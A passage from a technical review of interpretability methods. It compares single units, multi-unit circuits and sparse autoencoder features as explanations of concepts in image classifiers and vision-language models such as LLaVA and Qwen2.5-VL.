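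Unit 14504 in layer 8, whose words are about homes, would be a useful test case because it ranks highly at five scattered patches of one image. Its scores at those patches add up to 0.023, so switching it off there should lower the noun's logit by about that much, if the linear estimate holds. A researcher could then compare this drop with the effect of switching it off at the other 191 patches, which a list of the top 20 pairs leaves out.

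The result would still show only where the unit acts from. To find out what activated the unit there, a researcher would also have to edit the image, as in the earlier example of painting over a window. Supporting the claim that this unit explains the concept in this region requires both kinds of intervention.

An experiment by Bau and colleagues comes close to a regional test, although it concerns images that a network generates. They used a generative adversarial network trained to produce realistic pictures of churches. They found the 20 units in one layer that best matched doors, then forced those units to high values at one position of the layer's grid at a time. They did this for every position in 10,000 images and measured how many door pixels appeared.

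Setting the same units to the same values had different effects in different places. It readily added doors to buildings, especially where there was already a window, but almost never to trees or sky. The size and style of each door suited the building. So the effect of these units depends on the surrounding image, and a result from one region may not hold for another.

A researcher could run a similar experiment in a captioning model by copying a horse unit's activations from the part of one photograph that shows a horse to an empty part of another, then measuring whether the word "horse" becomes more probable. Jiang and colleagues similarly moved register neurons' activations to a chosen patch, but those neurons do not represent a concept.

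### Disturbing and editing five units at a time

Pan and colleagues tested much smaller sets. For each noun in LLaVA's description of a tree against a blue sky, they took the five units with the highest direct contributions and added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to each of those units' output weights.

| Units disturbed | New caption |
|---|---|
| Top five for "sky" | Fluent description of a tree and its leaves, with no sky |
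| Top five for "leaves" | Mostly fluent, with no leaves or sky, but with a place in Florida |
| Top five for "tree" | Repeated fragments about "Hamon's Garden" |
| Top five for "branches" | One string of meaningless syllables |
| Five random units | Same as the original |

It is striking that five units can do this, given how many the GPT-J experiment removed. The result for "sky" is close to what removing a set of units specific to that concept should produce. But the garbled captions for "tree" and "branches" point to general damage, because a model that had lost only the concept of branches would still be able to write a sentence.

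The way noise works offers an explanation. If $\varepsilon$ is the noise in unit $k$'s output weights, the MLP's output at position $i$ changes by

$$\Delta m_i = A_i^k \, \varepsilon$$

The disturbance adds a random vector to the residual stream, scaled in proportion to the unit's activation. Selecting units by direct contribution favors active ones, so the comparison with random units partly compares strong noise with weak noise. The noise also affects every position where the unit is active, including the words the model has just written. A fairer control would disturb five units that are equally active but favor unrelated words.

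Noise also adds something the model has never encountered, rather than removing what a unit normally contributes, as an ablation does. Even a unit with no role in "branches" could therefore garble the caption if it were active enough.

Pan and colleagues then replaced the noise with a calculated change. To make LLaVA write a new word in place of an old one, they adjust a unit's output weights from $w$ to $w'$ by gradient descent on the loss

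$$\mathcal{L} = A\,(w' \cdot u_{\text{old}} - w' \cdot u_{\text{new}}) + \beta\,\lVert w' - w \rVert$$

where $A$ is the unit's activation at the end of the text, $u_{\text{old}}$ and $u_{\text{new}}$ are the unembedding vectors of the two words, and $\beta$ is a penalty weight. The first part of the loss falls as the unit pushes harder towards the new word, and the penalty discourages large changes.

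For a picture of a white cat asleep in a tree, this replaced "cat" with "monkey", "clock", "iPhone", "food" or "computer". InstructBLIP kept most of the sentence, describing, for example, a white computer sleeping in a tree. Some of LLaVA's captions changed more, and the one for "clock" mentioned a clock three times.

These edits show that the selected units can control the word, but they are weak evidence that the units represent cats. When the activation is positive, the first part of the loss falls fastest if $w'$ moves in the direction $u_{\text{new}} - u_{\text{old}}$. That direction depends on the two words, not on what the unit's weights originally favored. The same procedure could probably turn any sufficiently active unit into one that replaces "cat" with "clock".

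A test on other images is more informative. Pan and colleagues edited LLaVA using one photograph of a bird, with "cat" and then "horse" as the new word. For a second bird photograph, the edited models described a cat in a puddle and a horse in a pond. For an image of a river with no bird, both gave the same caption as the unedited model.

The result suggests that the edited units are active mainly when LLaVA is about to write "bird". If they were strongly active for every image, we might expect a cat to appear in LLaVA's description of the river too. However, this evidence rests on a single photograph without a bird. Pictures of a butterfly, an aircraft or an empty nest would be harder tests. The units may also respond to the coming word rather than to the bird itself, since Pan and colleagues choose them by their activity at the end of the text.

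### The case for many units

Most of the tests above remove several units at once because researchers expect units to work together. Pan and colleagues list their focus on single units as a limitation. How many units a concept needs is partly a separate question, and evidence on it dates back to studies of older image classifiers.

Fong and Vedaldi (2018), in *Net2Vec*, compared the best single filter for a concept with a weighted combination of all the filters in a layer. They mainly studied AlexNet, an early convolutional classifier, using over 60,000 images with labels for concepts such as colors, materials, object parts and objects. To predict where a concept appears, they used

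$$M = \sigma\!\left(\sum_k w_k \,[A_k > T_k]\right)$$

where $\sigma$ is a function that converts any number to one between 0 and 1, $w_k$ is a learned weight, and the bracket is 1 wherever filter $k$ exceeds its threshold $T_k$. The threshold keeps the top 0.5% of the filter's activations over all images. A single filter is the special case in which one weight is 1 and the rest are 0.

Combinations of filters did at least as well as the best single filter for 92% of concepts in the first convolutional layer and 76% in the last, measured by overlap with human outlines. When the task was to judge whether an image contained the concept, combinations did at least as well for between 85% and 90% of concepts. For some colors, the combination performed up to four times as well as the best single filter.

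The number of filters needed depended on the concept and the task. In the last convolutional layer, outlining objects worked best with about 16 filters, and materials or parts with about 8. Colors needed 128. For judging whether a concept was present, results for most categories stopped improving at about 50 filters, while scenes came close to their best result with 15. The 16-filter version has since become a standard baseline, for example in *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions* (2023).

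The single filters also missed many examples. For "dog" and "train", the best filter had no overlap with the object in many images, often because none of its activations passed the threshold. Someone who looked only at the filter's strongest responses would not notice these misses.

Filters were shared between concepts too. Filter 66 in the last convolutional layer appears to respond to the torsos of farm animals, and it outlined sheep, horses and cows. If a researcher labeled it "horse" from one photograph, the label would be too narrow because the filter would recur on sheep and cows. Some sharing is unavoidable because there are more concepts than filters, but about 15% of the filters in the first layer were each the best single filter for at least 20 concepts, nearly twice that layer's average of 10.7.

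*Net2Vec* shows what a researcher can read from a layer, which may differ from what the network uses. With enough training data, a combination of filters should never do worse than any one of them, so the number of concepts for which it does better is not surprising. Many of its failures came from a lack of data. In the last layer, 103 of the 133 failures to judge whether a concept was present involved concepts with no more than 20 positive training examples. The points at which performance levels off are more informative, but the network's later layers might still combine the filters differently.

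*Attribution and Application of Multiple Neurons in Multimodal Large Language Models* applies a similar idea to vision-language models. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) describe the relation between units and concepts with fuzzy sets, in which membership is a matter of degree. A unit could belong strongly to "horse" and weakly to "field", so it doesn't need a single label. They report that adjusting activations according to these sets improved answers to questions about images. This suggests that the sets are useful, though an adjustment can improve answers even if the degrees of membership are inaccurate.

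### Following a concept through the layers

Also in 2025, Kwon, Lee and Choi, in *Granular Concept Circuits*, looked for sets of connected units across several layers of an image classifier. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Find starting units whose activation for the chosen image is in the top 1% of their activations over all images.
2. Set a starting unit to zero and measure how much the activation of each unit in the next layer falls.
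3. Keep a unit in the next layer if the fall is large and if the images that activate it most overlap enough with those that activate the starting unit most.
4. Repeat from the units just added until no more qualify.

The overlap requirement is meant to remove connections between units that affect each other but respond to different things. Each starting unit produces a separate circuit. For a photograph of a scoreboard, the method found 17 circuits, including ones that seem to represent the sky, flags and a clock. Some circuits recurred for images of different classes, such as one for wheels that appeared for tanks, minibuses and moving vans, as a good wheel detector should.

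To test the circuits, Kwon and colleagues removed their units from four networks and measured the average logit over 100 images. They compared this with removing equal numbers of random units and of units outside the circuits:

| Condition | ResNet-50 | ResNet-101 | VGG-19 | MobileNetV3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 17.17 | 17.46 | 20.94 | 17.34 |
| Circuit units removed | 6.41 | 6.18 | 12.93 | 12.95 |
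| Random units removed | 15.66 | 13.80 | 19.03 | 15.01 |
| Units outside the circuits removed | 16.12 | 14.58 | 19.93 | 15.88 |

The circuits clearly affect the classification more than either control does. But their starting units are unusually active for the image and the controls may not be, so this comparison has the same weakness as the one in the GPT-J study. The table also doesn't show whether the flag circuit carries information about flags.

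One example does compare different circuits in the same image. ResNet-50 mistook a schipperke, a small black dog, for a soccer ball. Setting a circuit associated with soccer balls to zero raised the logit of the correct class, and so did doubling the activity of a circuit associated with black animals. Random or general-purpose units would be unlikely to produce both effects. However, this is only one image, and Kwon and colleagues selected the circuits with the largest effects.

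Kwon and colleagues note that a concept can be spread over several circuits, especially when the threshold for a connection is strict, so even a whole circuit may not contain all of it.

### The case for a few units

The best evidence that a few units can matter a great deal comes from Bau and colleagues' scene classifier. Removing the 20 units most important to "ski resort" reduced accuracy on that class to near chance. When Bau and colleagues instead kept those 20 units and removed the other 492 in the layer, accuracy at distinguishing ski resorts from other scenes fell only from 81.4% to 77.7%, although accuracy over all 365 classes fell from 53.3% to 2.1%.

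The pattern held for the other classes. Removing each class's 20 most important units lowered its accuracy to 53.0% on average, where chance is 50%. Removing the 492 least important units lowered accuracy by only 3.6 points on average. Bau and colleagues ranked the units on training images and measured accuracy on different images, so chance effects in the ranking cannot explain the result. Melander and colleagues used contribution modes and found a similar concentration in ResNet-50.

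This is stronger than a comparison with random units. The 20 units are nearly necessary and nearly sufficient for the class, but far from sufficient for other classes. A set of only general-purpose units would not behave this way.

This is still evidence for 20 units, not for one. The units also can't each belong to only one class. Choosing 20 units for each of 365 classes means making 7,300 selections from 512 units, so each unit is selected about 14 times on average. Bau and colleagues found that, in this network, the units most important to many classes were also the easiest to interpret. A snow unit, for example, could help the network recognize ski resorts, glaciers and mountain villages.

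That result is compatible with the general-purpose units described earlier, because the two findings concern different kinds of recurrence. A snow unit recurs across classes that contain snow, while a register neuron recurs whatever the image contains. Counting the classes in which a unit recurs can't distinguish the two, so a researcher also needs to check whether the unit still responds when the snow is removed.

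Bau and colleagues' image generator shows the limits of single units more directly. A threshold on the activation of unit 314, which matched windows, predicted with 78.2% accuracy whether a picture would contain a large window. But the network often generated large windows without activating the unit, so other units could apparently produce them. In a version trained on churches, removing 20 tree units reduced the area of trees by only 53.3%.

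An attack on the scene classifier can also make a unit respond where its concept is absent. Bau and colleagues changed a ski resort picture in ways people cannot see, so that the network classified it as a bedroom. Activity fell in the units for snow, mountains, houses and trees, and rose in units for beds, sofas and people's heads at places where the picture showed none of these. The units still helped explain the decision, but their activity no longer matched what the picture showed. A label based on ordinary photographs may not hold for images designed to mislead the network.

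The evidence for many units and the evidence for a few conflict less than they first seem to. *Net2Vec* found that outlining an object took about 16 filters in one layer, and Bau and colleagues found that a scene class depended mainly on about 20 units. Both results suggest that a small group of units is involved, at least in convolutional classifiers. The GPT-J figures are harder to compare because they cover all 28 layers and concern a word in a caption. The number of removals needed to change a caption also varied widely between images.

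### Sparse autoencoder features

If a concept is spread over many units and each unit serves many concepts, a different set of components might fit concepts better. This is the reason for using sparse autoencoders. In a common version, the autoencoder converts the vector $h_p$ at patch $p$ into a much longer list of numbers $z_p$ and reconstructs it as $\hat h_p$:

$$z_p = \text{Top}_k\big(\text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\, h_p)\big) \qquad\qquad \hat h_p = W_{\text{dec}}\, z_p$$

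where $\text{Top}_k$ keeps the $k$ largest values and sets the rest to zero. Each entry of $z_p$ is a feature. If a raw unit responds to both horses and brickwork, the autoencoder could in principle learn one feature for each. The horse feature would then no longer recur on the stable wall.

We might therefore expect features to recur less than raw units. With $D$ features and at most $k$ active at each patch, the average feature is active at no more than $k/D$ of patches, which is about 0.1% if $D$ is 32,768 and $k$ is 32.

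But the limit applies only to the average. Ten features could be active at every patch of every image, leaving 22 places for all the others, without changing the average. Such features could help with reconstruction. If all the patch vectors share a large constant component, one permanently active feature could reproduce it efficiently, unless the autoencoder subtracts it separately. Outlier patches that are nearly the same in every image could also have their own features, which would recur at those patches in every image.

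In *NeuronEye*, Yan, Chen and colleagues (2026) apply this version of the autoencoder to the image patches in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a vision-language model. They discard features that are active in too few images and use another model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to label the rest based on the image regions that activate them most. They then group the features into 64 clusters by the similarity of their labels. When a user asks a question about an image, the system selects relevant clusters, finds the patches where those clusters are most active and strengthens the selected features there. A separate step weakens the directions that dominate the patch vectors in a later layer.

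The method raised accuracy on CV-Bench, a set of questions about visual and spatial relations, from 78.5% to 81.6%. To check whether the meaning of the clusters mattered, Yan and colleagues also assigned features to clusters at random. Both results below are without the separate weakening step:

| Version | CV-Bench overall | Questions about distance |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 78.5 | 76.2 |
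| Features in random clusters | 78.6 | 76.6 |
| Features in clusters by meaning | 80.9 | 84.0 |

This is a better control than choosing random units because both versions use features from the same autoencoder and add them to the model in the same way. The difference suggests that the labels capture something useful about groups of features. A version with the weakening step but no sparse features scored 79.4% overall, compared with 81.6% for the full system, so a smaller part of the gain does not require the autoencoder.

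The benefits did not extend to every task or model. On LLaVA-1.6-7B, accuracy rose by 12.1 points on questions about relations but fell by 8.3 points on counting. On medical images, Qwen's accuracy fell from 65.3% to 63.1%. Yan and colleagues attribute this drop to training the autoencoder on everyday photographs.

*NeuronEye* does not measure whether features recur less than raw units do. The filter removes features active in too few images but sets no upper limit. The published equations also contain no constant term, so the autoencoder may need some widely active features to reconstruct what all patches have in common. An always-active feature could receive a label from its strongest patches, just as a raw unit could.

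The system's success also doesn't show that one feature explains one concept, since it uses clusters of features. Accuracy was lower with 128 clusters than with 64. Yan and colleagues suggest this may be because features for closely related concepts ended up in separate clusters. If several features together represent the concept of a horse, each might appear for only some horses. Its recurrence would then be low because the concept is split among several features, not because the feature is more specific.

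To compare raw units and autoencoder features fairly, researchers would score both from the same layer on the same images, then count how often each unit or feature recurs across images that share a concept and across images that do not. The uncorrected rates would favor the features, because there are many more of them and only a few can be active at once. The ratio $L_u(c)$ introduced earlier would partly correct for this by comparing each feature's frequency for one concept with its overall frequency. Researchers would also need to plot the whole distribution, because a few features active at nearly every patch would barely change the average.
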